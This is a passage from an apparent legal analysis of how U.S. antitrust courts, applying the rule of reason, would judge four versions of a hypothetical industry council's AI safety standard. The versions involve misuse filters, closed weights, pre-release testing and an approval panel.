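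A plaintiff must first prove substantial harm to competition, and few plaintiffs do. The Ninth Circuit cites research by outside parties finding that courts decided 90% of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 at this step, and 97% of those since 1999. A plaintiff can offer direct evidence, such as higher prices, or show that the defendant has market power and that the restraint harms competition. Apple had market power with a share of 52% to 57% and barriers that kept competitors out. The Council's members have 80%, and customers insist on their approval, so market power would probably be the easiest part of the case to prove under any version.

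| Version | Whom it excludes | The Council's justification | Alternative that a plaintiff could propose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All open-weight models, and firms that can't afford the filter | Strong if the filter demonstrably works | B or D | Depends on the quality of measurement |
| B | Models that fail, and firms that can't pay for the test | Strong if the test predicts real misuse | A cheaper test in stages | The Council probably wins |
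| C | Few firms | Weaker, because it guarantees no result | Shorter paperwork for small firms | The Council almost certainly wins |
| D | Firms that the panel wrongly rejects or delays | Strong, with the same doubt about the test as B | A second listed technique | The Council probably wins if the panel is independent |

Under version A, the open-weight developer has the best evidence of harm. According to the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff with proof of market power can succeed at this step by showing that a restraint excludes competitors with different products and so reduces choice. Version A takes every open-weight model away from large customers, including those that want to run a model on their own computers. The small closed developer has a weaker case because it can stay in the market by paying $5.1 million. It would need to show that many firms faced the same cost and that some had left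 or raised their prices.

Versions B, C and D exclude fewer firms as written, but a biased tester, auditor or panel could exclude more in practice. A court would then look at how the Council behaved, as courts did in the cases about conduit and boiler controls.

### Does safety count as a benefit to competition?

If the plaintiff proves harm to competition, the Council must show that its rule also benefits competition. In Epic v. Apple, Epic argued that Apple's concern for security was a social goal rather than a competitive one. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because security made iPhones more attractive and set them apart from other phones. Buyers who cared more about low prices could choose an Android phone.

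The Council could argue that customers want protection against biological misuse and can't judge it themselves. But Apple had set rules for its own product, which the Ninth Circuit distinguished from competitors agreeing to stop competing and then citing safety as a justification. Version A leaves large customers with no approved open-weight model to choose, so the Council could use only part of Apple's argument.

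Most of the people the standard protects would never have bought a model, and it is unclear how much weight a court could give to their protection. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about payments to college athletes, the Supreme Court (2021) refused to give a sports association special treatment and said such requests should go to Congress. The Council would do better to stress what buyers gain, such as reliable information and less risk of being linked to an attack. A court would probably accept that argument, given what the Supreme Court wrote about safety standards in *Allied Tube*.

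### When is version B or D a less restrictive alternative to A?

The plaintiff can still win by proposing a less restrictive clause, but under *Alston*, companies don't have to use the least restrictive means available. The Ninth Circuit requires the alternative to be substantially less restrictive and "virtually as effective", without significantly increasing costs. This test is settled in the Ninth Circuit, though other courts may word theirs differently.

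Version B would meet the effectiveness test if the measurements were good. Suppose several laboratories get the same results, and monitoring after release shows that models passing B's test cause no more trouble than models with the filter. The small closed developer could then argue that the filter requirement adds cost without adding protection.

Cost is a greater obstacle for B than it first appears. Suppose the Council regulates four large developers that already use the filter and one small developer that doesn't. In the first year, version A costs the five developers $5.5 million in total. Version B costs $10 million, because all five must pay for testing. Version D costs $2.4 million, because the four large developers show an inspector their filters and the small one takes the test. A court might find that B significantly increases costs, but it would have difficulty finding the same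 of D. No precedent settles whether a court should add up costs in this way.

The argument for B also fails if the test measures risk poorly. Suppose testers succeed in one of 1,000 attempts against either refusal training or the filter. After release, someone discovers an attack that succeeds once in 20 attempts against refusal training but only once in 200 against the filter. Version B would have approved both models, although one was ten times as easy to misuse. B would therefore not protect as well as A, even though the test score was accurate for the attacks the testers knew.

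Epic lost on a similar point. It proposed that Apple use its existing Mac system, which scans apps for malware automatically, without human review. Apple showed that its reviewers sometimes caught new attacks that the scan missed, and Epic didn't explain how software could do the same. A plaintiff proposing version B would likewise have to explain how testers would find the attacks that the filter stops.

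The Council's evidence may be no better. An inspector can confirm that a filter is installed without knowing whether it would stop a new attack. In *Alston*, the association's poorly defined and weakly supported justification gave the athletes more room to propose alternatives. If the Council can prove only that filters help somewhat, the small developer should have to show only that its alternative helps as much. But the plaintiff bears the burden of proof on alternatives, and the trial judge in *Epic* relied partly on anecdotes when accepting Apple's case for human review. So the Council is more likely to win if neither side can measure safety well.

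A plaintiff may also be unable to get the evidence it needs. In its commentary *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space*, the American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, criticises the Ninth Circuit's test as onerous because the defendant often knows most about the alternatives. The Council's members would have years of results from their own filters, while the small developer would have results only from its own model. The developer could demand the Council's records during the lawsuit, but that would take time and money.

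### The filter and the closed weights are separate restraints

A court could uphold one half of version A and reject the other. In *Epic*, the Ninth Circuit considered alternatives to Apple's app store rule and its payment rule separately.

The small closed developer objects only to the filter. If its refusal training fails after release, it can add the filter, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. The Council therefore risks less by relying on a test, and a court would be more likely to accept version B as an alternative to the filter in this developer's case.

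The open-weight developer can't repair copies already downloaded, so its safeguards have to resist any attack invented later, while a test before release covers only known attacks. The Council would therefore have a strong argument that B doesn't protect as well as closed weights, at least for a model that could give serious help with a weapon. The argument would be much weaker for a model that helps a novice no more than a search engine does.

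Version A could survive a lawsuit from either developer, even if half of it was unnecessary. The open-weight developer can readily show harm to competition but may not be able to propose an equally safe alternative. The small closed developer has a plausible alternative but may not be able to show enough harm.

Version D looks like the best alternative because it keeps the filter as one way to comply. However, a developer can also comply by passing B's test, so D is no safer than B if that test misses important attacks. A careful plaintiff would propose a narrower version of D in which passing the test doesn't guarantee approval. The panel would consider the test results along with other evidence, such as the model's capabilities and whether the developer could withdraw it. When in doubt, the panel could refuse approval, and the developer could still comply by using the filter.

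A plaintiff proposing version D should bring a complete draft to court, specifying who chooses the panel, who pays for it and what evidence it accepts. Epic also suggested keeping human review and letting developers sell the approved apps elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit accepted that this would be just as secure, but Epic hadn't worked out how Apple would be paid for its technology. Courts also avoid ordering arrangements that they can't reasonably supervise. Citing the aviation and building rules would help show that such a system can work, although Epic lost even with an alternative that Apple already used on Macs.

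Version C would exclude fewer firms than A, but it would probably fail as an alternative to A because a plaintiff would struggle to show that it was virtually as effective. Two developers could both keep good records even if one's model was far easier to misuse than the other's.

### What if the alternative is slightly less safe?

The law professor Hemphill (2016) points out that less restrictive alternatives are usually also less effective. If an alternative works equally well, a court doesn't need to compare the restraint's benefits with its harms. Hemphill argues that a slightly less effective alternative can still give the court a basis for condemning the restraint, but the court would have to ask whether the restraint's extra benefit justifies its extra harm.

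Suppose version D would let an extra 20 dangerous answers reach users each year compared with version A, but would bring six competitors back into the market and cut prices by 15%. If the answers only helped people write convincing spam, customers might be much better off under D. If any one could help kill thousands of people, a court would probably prefer A. Hemphill's approach therefore helps an excluded developer least when the feared harm is catastrophic.

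Even when a plaintiff can't show a suitable alternative, the Ninth Circuit requires judges to weigh the restraint's harms against its benefits. But the court doubts that this step adds much and expects it usually to confirm that the restraint is lawful.

### What the Council could do before it votes

Federal enforcers have given little guidance on this kind of choice. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) set 21 May as the end of the comment period for new guidelines on cooperation among competitors. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

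The Council could reduce its risk by developing the test as a joint research project. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. The law covers experiments and the exchange of research results, but not agreements that restrict output. Developing version B's test would therefore fit the law fairly well. Version A's ban on publishing parameters would fit less well, because a plaintiff could describe it as an agreement not to supply a type of product.

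Before they vote, the members could also use that project to compare the filter with refusal training and filtered training data. Outside testers would invent new attacks for the comparison. If the filter proved much better, the Council would have the evidence it needed to defend version A. If the methods performed equally well and the Council still required the filter, an excluded developer could use the Council's own results to prove a less restrictive alternative existed.
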